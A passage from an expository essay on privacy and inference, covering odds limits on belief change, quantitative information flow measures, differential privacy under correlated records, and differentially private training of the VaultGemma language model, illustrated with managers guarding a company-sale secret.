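and the person who moves up by the full amount is the one who starts at 1/(1 + √k). With a limit of 2, the largest possible rise is 17 points, from 41% to 59%. With a limit of 20, it is 63 points, from 18% to 82%. Neither of the two assistants who saw the three trips was therefore quite the worst case, though the newspaper reader came close.

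### What an odds limit lets through

An odds limit doesn't address the assistant with the cousin at the bank. This assistant can stay at 95%, and with a limit of 20 the diaries could even raise that to 99.7%. No rule about diaries could keep from the assistant what the assistant already knew, which is the reason to judge the diaries by the change they cause. But managers who care about keeping the secret, rather than about who is to blame for losing it, will still want to know who starts at 95%.

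Small changes near a decision threshold are more awkward. Imagine an assistant who will buy shares in the company as soon as a sale seems more likely than not. Going from 48% to 52% would lead the assistant to buy, but it multiplies the odds by only 1.17, which even a very strict limit of 1.2 would allow. Going from 0.01% to 1% multiplies the odds by about 100 but doesn't change what the assistant does. Kazan and colleagues quote critics of differential privacy who object that people whose risk of exposure is already high "will care a great deal about small increases", while a large proportional increase may not bother someone whose risk stays low.

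Limiting the change in credence only partly addresses the concern that the evidence will change someone's decision. If the odds can change by a factor of at most 1.2, the credence changes by less than 5 percentage points, but someone may be only 2 points from the threshold at which they would decide differently. Unless the limit allows no change at all, it cannot guarantee that everyone's decision stays the same.

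Kazan and Reiter (2023), in *Prior-itizing Privacy*, suggest letting the limit vary with the prior. They say an agency might accept a tenfold increase in credence for an intruder who starts at 0.1%, but at most a 1.2-fold increase for one who starts at 40%. In one of their examples, a healthcare provider wants to publish how many people in each demographic group have a certain cancer, without revealing who they are. It might decide that anyone whose credence that a particular patient has the cancer starts below 3.3% (a third of 10%) may not end above 10%, and that nobody else's credence may more than triple.

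The provider publishes one set of figures for everybody, though, so the strictest requirement on this curve applies to the whole release. Kazan and Reiter's formula puts the strictest point at the changeover, where the odds may rise by a factor of about 3.2. If the provider had forbidden tripling at every prior, the factor would have been 3. Being more relaxed about people with low priors therefore hardly loosens the overall limit here, although other curves could give more room.

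A ceiling is simpler in one respect, because checking it requires only the reasoner's present credence, while checking a limit on movement also requires a starting point. If the managers allow the diaries to double the odds and start the count afresh every Monday, an assistant who begins at 1% could reach 91% in ten weeks without exceeding the weekly allowance. The limit therefore has to cover everything the assistant has seen in the diaries since the rule began.

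### Forbidding a jump

Evfimievski, Gehrke and Srikant (2003) combined the two approaches. They studied data collection in which people's records are randomised to protect their privacy, and an analyst then corrects for the randomness in the totals. They worried that this can protect privacy on average but fail for particular records, because some randomised values may let the analyst infer a person's secret with high confidence.

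Their definition of a breach uses two credences, ρ₁ and a higher one, ρ₂. A ρ₁-to-ρ₂ breach occurs when the analyst's credence that a person has some property starts at or below ρ₁ and some possible output would raise it to ρ₂ or more. With ρ₁ at 5% and ρ₂ at 50%, for instance, the rule forbids any output that would lead an analyst who thought the property at most 5% likely to think it at least 50% likely.

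This definition has some of the advantages of a ceiling, because ρ₂ can be set at the credence at which people would start to act. Anyone who was already above ρ₂ does not violate it, so the assistant with the cousin does not either. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) mentions two similar definitions, adversarial privacy and membership privacy, which also limit what an attacker may believe afterwards based on what the attacker believed before.

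Evfimievski and colleagues also gave a way to prevent such breaches without knowing how common the property is. They called it amplification. Let γ be the largest factor by which any output can be more probable under one hidden value than under another. *Information-theoretic Estimation of the Risk of Privacy Leaks* (2025) restates their condition, which is that there can be no ρ₁-to-ρ₂ breach if

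γ < (ρ₂/ρ₁) × (1 − ρ₁)/(1 − ρ₂)

The right-hand side is the odds at ρ₂ divided by the odds at ρ₁, so the condition follows from Bayes' rule. Someone at or below ρ₁ has odds of at most ρ₁/(1 − ρ₁), and evidence that multiplies these by at most γ leaves them below the odds at ρ₂. For a jump from 5% to 50%, the odds go from 1/19 to 1, so γ must be below 19. A source that answers the forbidden question directly, but gives the wrong answer 5% of the time at random, has a likelihood ratio of 0.95/0.05, which is also 19. This source just fails the condition, because it would take a person from 5% to exactly 50%.

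The condition rules out more than the definition does. Taken literally, the ban on jumping from 5% to 50% allows someone to go from 1% to 49%, or from 6% to certainty. It also allows someone to learn that there is no sale. It therefore shares most of the ceiling's faults. But a limit on γ applies to every reader and to both answers. If no diary entry, or collection of entries, can multiply or divide the odds by as much as 19, an assistant who starts at 1% stays below about 16%, one who starts at 6% stays below 55%, and the newspaper reader at 30% stays between about 2% and 89%. The limit would also prevent a jump from 50% to 95%, which takes the same factor of 19.

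So the pair of credences is probably most useful for choosing the odds limit. Few managers could say whether they want a limit of 5 or 50, but many could say that no one who thinks a sale has a 1-in-20 chance should be able to come away thinking it an even bet. The odds limit can then be calculated from those two credences, and the diaries have to satisfy that limit.

The finance director's three trips, with a likelihood ratio of 20, don't satisfy it, because they would raise a person's credence in a sale from 5% to 51%. The assistant who keeps the diary started at 1% and reached 17%, so this assistant didn't breach the rule, and hiding the trips would make the diary harder to keep for no benefit. To make an exception, the managers would have to find out what the assistant already thinks about a sale, and they probably couldn't ask without giving the assistant another clue.

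## Can quantitative information flow measure the leak?

Once the managers have chosen an odds limit, they need to work out, before anyone reads a diary, how much it could reveal. Computer scientists have the same problem with programs that handle passwords, votes and medical records, and they call its study quantitative information flow. They first aimed for a stricter standard called "non-interference", which means that nothing an observer sees depends on the secret. Useful systems rarely meet it. An election, for example, has to publish a result, which reveals something about how people voted.

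### The diary as a channel

The field treats a system as a channel, which is a table of the probabilities with which each hidden state produces each observation. For the finance director's trips, the table is small:

| Hidden state | Trips in the diary | No trips in the diary |
|---|---|---|
| Sale under way | 40% | 60% |
| No sale | 2% | 98% |

The observer knows this table, starts with a prior and updates it by Bayes' rule. *A new measure for dynamic leakage based on quantitative information flow* (Soares, Alvim and Fernandes, 2025) describes leakage as the difference between the information an attacker has about the secret before and after the system runs. This description doesn't specify what counts as information, and researchers have used several measures.

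### Bits, guesses and rewards

The oldest of them, mutual information, comes from Claude Shannon's theory of communication. Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy: multiply the probability of each possible answer by the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability, and add up the results. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit. For an assistant who gives a sale a 1% probability, the entropy is 0.081 bits. Mutual information is the average amount by which an observation lowers the entropy. Looking for the trips lowers the assistant's entropy to 0.068 bits on average, so the mutual information is about 0.013 bits.

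As Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2010) explain in *Differential Privacy versus Quantitative Information Flow*, entropy suits an attacker who can keep asking whether the secret is in a given set, and it gives the average number of questions the attacker needs. But some attackers, such as a thief with a stolen bank card, get only a few tries. Geoffrey Smith showed how badly mutual information can mislead in such cases, using an example that Issa, Wagner and Kamath (2018) repeat in *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage*. The example compares two programs that leak information about a 128-bit key. The first reveals the whole key if the key is divisible by 8, and otherwise reveals only that it isn't. The second always reveals the first 17 bits. The mutual information is 16.2 bits for the first program and 17 for the second, so the second looks slightly worse. But the first reveals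 the whole key one time in eight, while the second always leaves 2¹¹¹ possible keys.

Smith proposed measuring the chance of guessing the secret correctly in one try. Min-entropy leakage is the logarithm of the factor by which observation raises that chance, where the chance after observation is averaged over everything the observer might see. The newspaper reader, who starts with a 30% probability of a sale, would guess "no sale" and be right 70% of the time. With the diary, this reader can guess "sale" after seeing the trips and "no sale" otherwise, and will be right 80.6% of the time. The chance rises by a factor of 1.15, so the leakage is 0.20 bits.

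For the assistant who starts at 1%, the leakage is exactly zero. Even after seeing the trips, this assistant thinks a sale is only 17% likely and still guesses "no sale", so the guess is right 99% of the time with or without the diary. Since leakage can be zero even when the assistant's credence rises seventeenfold, it can't be used to limit changes in credence.

*Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2012) addresses this by letting the analyst choose the reward. A gain function g lists what each guess is worth in each hidden state, and g-leakage compares the best average reward before and after the observation. The rewards can give credit for a guess that is nearly right, right about part of the secret, or right within several tries. Suppose the assistant earns £99 for correctly guessing a sale and £1 for correctly guessing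 no sale. Without the diary, either guess is worth 99p on average. If the assistant guesses a sale only after seeing the trips, it can expect £1.37, or 1.38 times as much.

The choice of reward can change which of two systems looks safer. *Connections between g-leakage and the Dalenius desideratum* (Smith, 2014) considers a secret with three possible values, which we can think of as three equally likely suspects, two men and a woman. One informant rules out one of the two innocent suspects at random, which raises a detective's chance of naming the culprit from 33% to 50%. A second informant gives one of two signals, and the first signal has probability 2/3 if the culprit is a man and 1/4 if it is the woman. This raises the chance only to 47%. But if the detective only wants to know the culprit's sex, the second informant raises the chance of a correct guess from 67% to 69%. The first informant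 leaves it at 67%, although a third of the time he rules out the woman and so proves that the culprit is a man.

Analysts also have to choose between ratios and differences, as the managers did with credences. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities* (2014), Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues imagine a program that reveals the ten-bit password of one randomly chosen user out of 1,000. For an attacker who needs all 1,000 passwords, the chance of success rises from 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ to 2⁻⁹⁹⁹⁰. For an attacker who needs only one, no matter whose, it rises from about 1 in 1,000 to certainty. As ratios, both are increases of ten bits, but the first attacker still has almost no chance of success.

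### What an average hides

All three measures, as defined so far, average over what the observer might see. Suppose the secret is a fair coin toss, and a source reveals the result with probability 1 in 1,000 and otherwise stays silent. Its mutual information is 0.001 bits. Here it is beside two reports that always give an answer but are sometimes wrong:

| Evidence about a fair coin | Mutual information | Chance of a correct guess | Largest likelihood ratio |
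|---|---|---|---|
| Report that is right 80% of the time | 0.28 bits | 80% | 4 |
| Report that is right 50.05% of the time | 0.0000007 bits | 50.05% | 1.002 |
| Result revealed 1 time in 1,000 | 0.001 bits | 50.05% | ∞ |

A one-try guesser gains equally little from the last two sources. But nobody could learn much from a single report that is right 50.05% of the time, while the other source occasionally provides proof. Mutual information distinguishes the two, though someone who saw only the 0.001 bits for the source that occasionally provides proof would probably think the leak negligible.

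Averaging is sometimes acceptable. Issa and colleagues say their measure is for designers who can tolerate an observation that reveals the secret, provided it is rare enough. They had in mind attacks that spy on running programs, where an attacker sees many observations and the average describes them well. Averaging is harder to accept for a single secret that one disclosure would ruin. *Dobrushin Coefficients of Private Mechanisms Beyond Local Differential Privacy* (2026) warns that, because of "rare but revealing outputs", averages can severely underestimate what an attacker could infer.

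### One observation at a time

The obvious remedy is to measure each observation separately. Entropy is the wrong measure, because an informative observation can raise it. When the assistant sees the trips, its entropy rises from 0.08 to 0.65 bits, because 17% is much closer to even odds than 1%. Soares and colleagues review a similar case from an earlier paper by Bielova, in which a secret is 00 with probability 7/8, and 10 or 11 with probability 1/16 each. The program's output shows that the secret isn't 00, which tells the attacker the first digit. The attacker's entropy rises from 0.67 bits to 1, so the leakage is calculated as minus 0.33 bits.

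Pointwise maximal leakage is never negative. *Privacy protection under the exposure of systems' prior information* (2025) defines it as the logarithm of the largest factor by which one observation raises the probability of any event concerning the secret. In Bielova's example, the factor is 8, because the probabilities of 10 and 11 each rise from 1/16 to 1/2. For the assistant, the factor is 16.8 if the trips appear and 1.004 if they don't.

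*Pointwise Maximal Leakage* (Saeidian, Cervia and colleagues, 2022) introduces its measure with two channels that have the same average leakage. The secret has three equally likely values. In one channel, every observation raises the probability of the value it most favours from 33% to 67%, a factor of 2. In the other, the factor also averages 2, but it is 2 half of the time, 1.5 a third of the time, and 3 the remaining sixth of the time, when the observation proves which value is correct.

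As a limit on updating, pointwise maximal leakage has the same main fault as the ratio of probabilities, because the factor can never exceed one over the smallest prior. When the newspaper reader saw the holiday bookings and became almost certain that there was no sale, the factor was only 1.43, although the odds of a sale fell more than four-hundredfold.

The fault again disappears if the limit must hold for every prior. Issa and colleagues show that taking the worst case over both observations and priors gives local differential privacy, a relative of the differential privacy that statistical agencies use. *Contraction and Statistical Inference under Privacy for Uniformly Bounded Distributions* (2026) accordingly treats pointwise maximal leakage as a generalisation of local differential privacy.

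Managers might prefer a limit that allows rare exceptions, but making a source less informative can break such a limit. Suppose they let the factor exceed 1.2 at most 1 time in 1,000. A source that reveals a coin toss 1 time in 1,000 complies. Now suppose a careless clerk passes on its messages, and in another 1 case in 1,000 invents a result when the source was silent. When the clerk announces a result, it is right 75% of the time, a factor of 1.5. This happens 2 times in 1,000, which breaks the rule. Saeidian and colleagues found that guarantees of this kind can fail after such processing, and proposed a stricter version that still holds.

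### Facts linked to the secret

So far the secret has been the channel's input, but the managers want to protect a fact that is only linked to what the diary records. Researchers call this kind of leak Dalenius leakage, after the statistician Tore Dalenius. The computer scientist Cynthia Dwork credits him with the goal that nobody should be able to learn anything about a person from a database that they couldn't learn without it. She used an example about Alan Turing's height to show that this goal can't be achieved. Someone who knows that Turing is two inches taller than the average Lithuanian woman can learn his height from a table of average heights for Lithuania, whether or not the table includes his data.

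Smith thinks this account is "completely unfair to Dalenius". In the 1977 paper that Dwork seems to have had in mind, Dalenius recommended giving up on eliminating disclosure, which he wrote might be possible only by eliminating statistics. He asked for one measure of how much a release discloses and another of how much good it does.

For an average observation, the bound that limited leaks between encryption keys applies to any such link, and it has a simple formula. Let X be whatever the channel reads, y an observation, and F any fact that affects the observation only through X. Then the chance of guessing F correctly in one try rises by at most the factor

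Σ_y max_x P(y|x)

We calculate it by adding up the largest entry in each column of the channel's table. The trips give 0.40 + 0.98 = 1.38. A report on a yes-or-no question that is right 80% of the time gives 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. If an attacker has a 1 in 1,000 chance of guessing a password that is somehow connected with the answer to that question, the report can raise that chance to at most 1.6 in 1,000.

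To prove the bound, suppose someone sees y and guesses f. The probability that y occurs and the guess is right is the sum, over all values x of X, of P(f, x) P(y|x). Replacing each P(y|x) with max_x P(y|x) cannot decrease the sum, which becomes P(f) max_x P(y|x). P(f) is at most the probability that the best guess without any observation is right. Summing over all y gives the bound. The details of the link between F and X no longer matter after the replacement, so the bound also covers links that nobody has discovered yet.

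Alvim and colleagues proved this bound in their 2014 paper on additive leakage. Mestel (2019), in *Quantifying information flow in interactive systems*, showed that the bound can't be improved without knowing something about the link, because every channel has linked facts whose leakage comes as close to it as we like.

### Unusual rewards and unusual secrets

The same factor of 1.38 appeared earlier, when the assistant earned £99 for calling a sale and £1 for calling no sale. Bordenabe and Smith (2016) proved a result that explains the match in *Correlated secrets in quantitative information flow*. The most a channel can leak to someone who has one guess at a linked fact, across all possible links, equals the most it can leak about its own input across all gain functions.

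Smith sketches the argument in his slides. He multiplies each reward in the table by the prior probability of the state in which it is paid, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The new table has the form of a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of two secrets. The leakage is the same for a person trying to guess the linked secret as for the person collecting the rewards. In the assistant's case, £99 × 1% and £1 × 99% are both 99p, so they rescale to a half each. The assistant with uneven rewards and a 1% prior is therefore equivalent to someone with no special rewards and a 50% prior. That person's chance of guessing correctly rises from 50% to 69%, again a factor of 1.38.

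Analysts therefore can't dismiss a gain function as too strange to matter. If they want protection against every possible link, they also need protection against every possible reward. Bordenabe and Smith also show how to calculate tighter bounds when analysts know the probabilities of each secret on its own.

Issa and colleagues derived the same formula in a different way. They define maximal leakage as the logarithm of the largest factor by which an observation can raise the chance of guessing any function of X, including randomized functions. To show that the bound is reached, they "shatter" X into equally likely pieces. In the diary example, suppose every company is working on exactly one of 100 equally likely projects, one of which is a sale. Without the diary, an assistant has a 1% chance of guessing a company's project. With it, the assistant can guess "sale" if the diary shows the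 trips and one of the other 99 projects if it doesn't, which succeeds 1.38% of the time.

They also proved that the worst case stays the same if the attacker chooses what to guess after seeing the observation, needs only an approximate answer, or gets several tries. In one of their examples, someone types a password over a secure connection that sends each keystroke separately, so an eavesdropper can see the time between keystrokes. These timings can reveal something about the password because people type "ka" faster than "9k". Nobody could write down how every possible password affects the timings, but a designer who adds random delays only has to analyse how well the observed timings reveal the original ones.

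### How information fades along a chain

The diary clues in the lawyers example grew weaker as they passed through more links, and the data-processing inequality is the general form of this result. If F affects E only through X, then E carries no more information about F than it does about X, and no more than X carries about F. The inequality holds for mutual information, for maximal leakage and, on average, for every gain function. Summarising, garbling or reformatting a diary therefore cannot make it reveal more on average.

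In a single case, extra noise can still help an attacker. In an example from Soares and colleagues, a company answers questions about its health data truthfully with probability 2/3, then adds a second step that changes half of the "yes" answers to "no". Suppose the truth is "no", the first step wrongly produces "yes", and the second step changes it back to "no". An attacker who sees only the final answer would guess correctly, but would have guessed wrongly from the intermediate answer.

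For pointwise maximal leakage, part of the inequality holds for every observation separately. Saeidian and colleagues prove that an observation can't raise the probability of a linked fact by a larger factor than the largest factor by which it raises the probability of any value of X. This is because P(y|F) is an average of the entries P(y|x) in one column, so it lies between the smallest and largest of them. The same argument limits likelihood ratios. If no observation has a likelihood ratio above 4 between any two values of X, none has a ratio above 4 for F.

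The data-processing inequality has a stronger form that applies when we know how closely F and X are linked. Suppose X is a fair coin toss and F agrees with it 80% of the time. Then, whatever E is, the mutual information between E and F is at most 36%, or (0.8 − 0.2)², of that between E and X. In the lawyers example, E matched X 90% of the time and F 74% of the time, so it carried 0.53 bits about X and 0.17 bits about F, or 33% as much. Weaker evidence comes closer to the limit. Two such links in a row would preserve at most 13% of the information, and five at most 0.6%.

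The chance of a correct guess falls more slowly than the number of bits. In the same example, 60% of E's advantage over a coin toss remains, so measuring in bits overstates the loss from a long chain for an assistant who needs only a slight advantage.

### What the managers could do with the bound

With the plain bound, the managers don't have to list everything that goes along with a sale, but they do have to define X broadly. If X is just the director's travel, but a sale also affects how the director fills in the diary, X misses part of the sale's effect on the diary and the bound fails. Making X include everything the diary depends on solves this, but it can make the factor very large. Issa and colleagues calculate that when a system's input fully determines its output, the factor is the number of possible outputs. An accurate diary with twenty yes-or-no entries then has a factor of about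 a million.

Even a much smaller factor would be a weak limit on learning a yes-or-no fact, because doubling the chance of a correct guess can make it certain, as in the two-coin example. Just two 80% reports on unrelated questions have a combined factor of 1.6 × 1.6 = 2.56. The bound is much more useful for passwords, where the attacker's initial chance is so small that doubling it hardly matters.

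Averages do place some limit on rare events. An observation multiplies a reader's credence in each answer by some factor. The largest of these factors is never below 1, and its average is at most C, the sum of the column maxima. It can therefore reach t or more in at most (C − 1)/(t − 1) of cases, judged by the reader's own prior. For the trips, C is 1.38 and the assistant's credence in a sale rises by a factor of 16.8. The formula allows a rise that large in at most 2.4% of cases, which is about how often the assistant expects to see the trips.

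But no value of C above 1 rules out a source proving the secret. If C is 1.001, a source may still reveal the result of a coin toss 1 time in 1,000. If the managers approved one such source on each of the 250 working days in a year, and all of them reported independently on the same secret, the assistant would have about a 22% chance of receiving the answer that year.

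## Does differential privacy keep a fact from being learned?

Differential privacy, in its original form, limits every possible output separately, so it rules out even a source that reveals the secret only 1 time in 1,000. Statistical agencies and technology companies use it to publish figures about groups while hiding each person's data, and the US Census Bureau adopted it for the 2020 census. It looks much like the odds limit the managers wanted, but it protects one record in a database, and a secret can affect many records or none.

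### One record at a time

*Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (Kifer, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) uses the example of Jessie, a 52-year-old woman who answers a census. The bureau publishes the number of 52-year-old women, which is 523. If it had replaced Jessie's record with that of a 60-year-old man, the number would have been 522. A reader who has already counted the other 522 women learns Jessie's age from the figure, while a reader who knows nothing about the others learns almost nothing. Kifer and colleagues say that experts would disagree widely about which reader to assume.

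Differential privacy avoids the question by requiring the bureau to randomise what it publishes, so that 523 is almost as likely to appear without Jessie's record as with it. A publisher satisfies ε-differential privacy if, for any two databases x and x′ that differ in one record, and for any output o,

P(o | x) ≤ e^ε × P(o | x′)

The formula holds with the two databases in either order, so the ratio of the two probabilities lies between e^−ε and e^ε. The ratio can be at most about 1.105 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 7.4 when ε is 2.

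Publishers often add noise from a Laplace distribution to a count, so the probability of a published figure falls by a factor of e^ε with each step of one away from the true count. Replacing one record moves the true count by at most one, so it makes any published figure at most e^ε times as probable. With ε = 0.1, the published count is off by 10 on average, which hardly matters for a count of millions but makes a count of 12 useless.

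To apply this to the assistant, suppose a trade association asks 30 companies in confidence whether they are for sale, and publishes the number of "yes" answers with this noise and ε = 0.1. The assistant's company is one of the 30, so the forbidden fact is the content of one record. The published figure o multiplies the odds of a sale by P(o | yes) / P(o | no), where "yes" and "no" are the company's possible answers. The other 29 answers, which we can call y, also affect o, so each of these probabilities is an average:

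P(o | yes) = Σ_y P(y | yes) × P(o | yes, y)

P(o | no) = Σ_y P(y | no) × P(o | no, y)

For any y, the two databases differ in one record, so P(o | yes, y) is at most e^ε times P(o | no, y). If the companies' answers are independent, P(y | yes) equals P(y | no), so both averages give each y the same weight. P(o | yes) is then at most e^ε times P(o | no), and the same bound holds with yes and no swapped. The odds of a sale can therefore rise or fall by a factor of at most e^ε.

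Ghosh and Kleinberg (2016) give this derivation in *Inferential Privacy Guarantees for Differentially Private Mechanisms*. They call a limit on the odds "inferential privacy" and write it as ν, to distinguish it from ε, which the publisher controls. When the answers are independent, ν equals ε. An assistant who starts at 1% will stay between 0.9% and 1.1%, whatever figure the association publishes. The managers who settled on an odds limit of 19 could accept an ε as high as 2.9.

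According to Kazan and colleagues, other researchers reach a similar result by assuming that the reader already knows every record except one. Only one y is then possible, so there is nothing to average. This reader may not be the worst case. Someone who knows less may have more to learn from the published figure, because this reader has already learned whatever the other 29 answers reveal about the missing one.

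### The smoker who took no part

Kifer and colleagues use the first Cancer Prevention Study, which followed a large group of volunteers until 1972, to show what the definition leaves out. They describe it as the first study to link smoking to cancer conclusively. Anyone who reads it will think a chain-smoker born after 1972 is more likely to get lung cancer, and an insurer might charge that person more, even though the study cannot have used their data.

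Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the insurer gave the smoker a 1% chance of lung cancer before reading the study and 15% afterwards. The insurer's estimate of the odds rose by a factor of about 17, even though the study used none of the smoker's records.

Now suppose the smoker did take part, and the researchers published their results with ε = 0.1. Replacing his record with someone else's would have changed the probability of the published results by a factor of at most 1.105, whether or not he is going to get cancer. The insurer's odds that he will get cancer depend on the ratio of the probabilities in those two cases, so they would have changed by a factor of at most 1.105², or 1.22. The insurer's estimate would have ended up between 12.6% and 17.7%, so most of the rise from 1% would have happened without his record.

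Researchers disagree about whether to compare the insurer's 15% with its prior of 1% or with the figure it would have reached without the smoker's record. Kifer and colleagues prefer the second comparison, which they call posterior-to-posterior. They object that comparing posterior with prior counts everything a reader learns as a breach of privacy, including that smoking causes cancer. *Congenial Differential Privacy under Mandated Disclosure* (2020) defends the prior-to-posterior comparison as more practical because it measures the risk before and after an actual release. The posterior-to-posterior comparison requires the reader to imagine a second database with a fabricated entry.

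In the trade association's survey, the two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose one investment fund owns all 30 companies and will sell all of them or none, so the true count is 30 or 0. If the fund is selling, the association has a 50% chance of publishing a figure of 30 or more. Any such figure has a likelihood ratio of e³, or about 20, and raises the assistant's probability of a sale from 1% to 17%, just as the finance director's three trips did. If the association had changed this one company's answer to "no", the count would have been 29 or 0, and the same figure would have raised the probability to 15.5%. The company's own answer therefore accounts for less than 1.5 points of the 16-point rise.

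When the answers are independent, the two comparisons give the same result. A survey without the company's answer then provides no information about the company, so the assistant's probability stays at 1%.

The comparison with a replaced record has an advantage, because differential privacy limits the difference between the two cases without assuming that records are independent. *Composition Attacks and Auxiliary Information in Data Privacy* (2008) gives the limit as e^ε − 1, whatever the reader believed beforehand. With ε = 0.1, no credence can differ by more than about 10.5 percentage points between the two cases. The managers could rely on this limit even if they knew nothing about the fund, but they could not tell from it that the assistant had reached 17%.

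### Association and cause

Tschantz, Sen and Datta (2017), in *Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, argue that the disagreement is between association and causation. In their example, Ada and her son Byron are considering joining a differentially private survey about a genetic disease. Because they are related, each one's status is evidence about the other's. If both join, the published result will draw on two records with information about Ada's health, and she worries that a reader could learn twice as much about her.

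A reader who finds out that Byron has the disease will think it more likely that Ada has it. Tschantz and colleagues contrast this with an experiment, not possible at present, in which a scientist tosses a coin and gives Byron the disease if it lands heads. Byron's record would change, and the published result might shift slightly, but Ada's health would stay the same. Byron's status would no longer be evidence about Ada's, because the coin would determine whether Byron has the disease. If the scientist could change Ada's inherited status instead, Byron's might change with it. Both records would then affect the result, by as much as 2ε in total.

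Changing one record while leaving everything else alone can never have an effect larger than ε, however the people are related. Tschantz and colleagues conclude that differential privacy limits how much a record can cause the output to change, and that only people who want it to limit the association between a record and the output need to assume that records are independent. They use this to explain why specialists have long disagreed about what differential privacy assumes. Some papers state that it assumes independent records, some that it assumes a reader who knows all the records but one, and others that it assumes nothing.

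They also connect it with a distinction between "secrets about you" and "secrets from you", which they credit to the computer scientist Frank McSherry. Ada's health is a secret about her, and Byron can reveal something about it without her permission. Differential privacy protects her entry in the survey, which comes from her and which she can withhold.

In *Correspondences between Privacy and Nondiscrimination*, Datta, Sen and Tschantz (2018) compare privacy rules to American discrimination law. Disparate treatment roughly means treating someone worse because of their race or sex, while disparate impact means that one group suffers worse outcomes. For example, an employer who never looks at an applicant's sex may still reject most women by selecting for a trait more common among men. Differential privacy corresponds to a rule against disparate treatment, while a rule against disparate impact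 corresponds to a limit on what readers can learn by any means.

The managers' odds limit is that second kind of rule. It applies to the assistant's credence, and the managers don't care whether the evidence came from their company's answer or from the other 29.

### Inference from other people's data

Many defenders of differential privacy think it should allow such inferences. In 2021 Kenny and colleagues tested the Census Bureau's new system by predicting the ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their names and addresses. They used census figures on the ethnic make-up of neighbourhoods and statistics on how common each surname is in each group. They found that the predictions were about as accurate with the differentially private figures as with the 2010 ones, and concluded that the new system might not protect everyone's privacy.

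Ten specialists, including Bun and Desfontaines, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that the result shows the system worked as intended, because it preserved a statistical pattern without exposing anyone's census form. They compare the voters to a 40-year-old smoker, Mr. S, whose raised risk of cancer can be inferred from research done before he was born. To call that inference a violation of his privacy, they write, "is to define science to be a privacy attack." They add that a prediction from a person's name and address isn't about that individual, since it changes if she moves across the country.

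This is a good answer for someone who is deciding whether to fill in a census form and wants to know what harm the form could do. It doesn't help a voter who wants her ethnicity to stay unknown, because a stranger can guess it equally well whether or not she fills in the form. It also doesn't matter much to her that the guess would change if she moved, because a conclusion drawn from any evidence would change if the evidence were different. The assistant, for example, would have reached a different credence if the finance director had travelled to a different city.

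If the compilers of the 1000 Genomes catalogue had published only differentially private statistics, they could have protected every donor and still left the correlations clear enough for someone to infer Watson's hidden gene.

Bun and colleagues have a strong case against banning all such inferences. Medical research would be pointless if nobody could apply it to people outside the study. Dwork, with Moni Naor, also proved that her point about Turing's height applies to any useful release if readers can have arbitrary background knowledge. But the managers want to protect only one fact, and frameworks such as Pufferfish let them specify it.

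### Twins, clones and distant relatives

Someone who wants to keep using differential privacy can instead ask how much correlation it tolerates. Ghosh and Kleinberg begin with Athena, whose twin, Adina, always has the same record as she does, either 0 or 1. Under differential privacy, changing one record can multiply the probability of an output by at most e^ε. The twins' records always change together, so the probability can be multiplied by up to e^2ε. A reader's log odds about Athena can therefore move by up to 2ε, and with n identical people in the database they can move by up to nε.

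The investment fund's 30 companies are clones in this sense. A diary can have the same problem, because a sale may affect many entries. If the managers blur each entry enough to give it an ε of 0.1, but a sale affects 40 entries, reading the diary can still multiply a reader's estimate of the odds of a sale by e⁴, or about 55.

For correlations between none and perfect, Ghosh and Kleinberg give an exact formula for the worst case. It applies to yes-or-no records that are "positively affiliated", which roughly means that one person's "yes" never makes another's less likely, whatever everyone else has answered. Here is what the formula gives with ε = 0.1 if Athena's relatives each match her some of the time, and nothing else connects their records:

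| Relatives in the database | Largest change in log odds about Athena | Largest factor for the odds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 1.11 |
| 1 who matches her 90% of the time | 0.18 | 1.20 |
| 1 identical twin | 0.20 | 1.22 |
| 10 who match her 90% of the time | 0.90 | 2.5 |
| 100 who match her 55% of the time | 1.10 | 3.0 |
| 99 clones | 10 | 22,000 |

A hundred distant relatives can together reveal more about Athena than ten close ones, even if each distant relative is barely more informative about her than a coin toss. She has probably never met most of the distant relatives, though she could name the close ones.

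Ghosh and Kleinberg prove that adding Laplace noise to a total, as the trade association did, can reach these limits, so for records of this kind it is as bad as any differentially private method can be. But the limits apply to extreme outputs, such as a published total of zero or less. An ordinary output will usually reveal less.

Ghosh and Kleinberg also give a bound for any kind of weak correlation. They measure the influence of one person's record on another's by changing the first record while holding everyone else's fixed. The influence is half the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which this change can alter the probability of any statement about the other person's record. If the influences on each person add up to at most 1 − δ, the log odds about anyone can move by at most 2ε/δ.

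With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.5, the limit is 0.4, so the odds can change by a factor of at most 1.49. An assistant who starts at 1% could reach 1.5%, and the largest rise for anyone is about 10 points, from 45% to 55%. If the records were independent, the largest rise would be 2.5 points. If the managers want an odds limit of 19 and are confident that δ is at least 0.5, they can use the bound in reverse and ask the publisher for an ε of 0.74 or less.

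If 0 and 1 are equally common, though, a single relative who matches Athena 73% of the time is enough to bring the total influence to 0.5. At 88% the influence reaches 1, and the bound no longer gives any limit. The exact formula gives only 0.18 for one relative who matches Athena 90% of the time, so the general bound can be very loose. But Ghosh and Kleinberg show that in large family trees the true limit does grow in proportion to ε/δ.

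They also found that the limit can change abruptly. The same mathematics describes how a magnet can suddenly become magnetised after a small change in temperature. A slight increase in ε, or in how strongly a reader thinks people's records are correlated, can sometimes greatly increase what the reader learns. Managers with only a rough idea of the correlations may therefore badly misjudge the limit.

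### A language model that forgets single passages

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a small language model with one billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Sinha and McKenna (2025) describe it as the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. At each step of training, the software limits how much any one passage can change the parameters, sums the changes from about half a million passages, and adds random noise to the total.

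The protected record is a sequence of 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words), or roughly 750 English words, and each sequence has an ε of at most 2. Sinha and McKenna write that if information about a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact". If many sequences contain relevant information, the model will generally be able to supply it.

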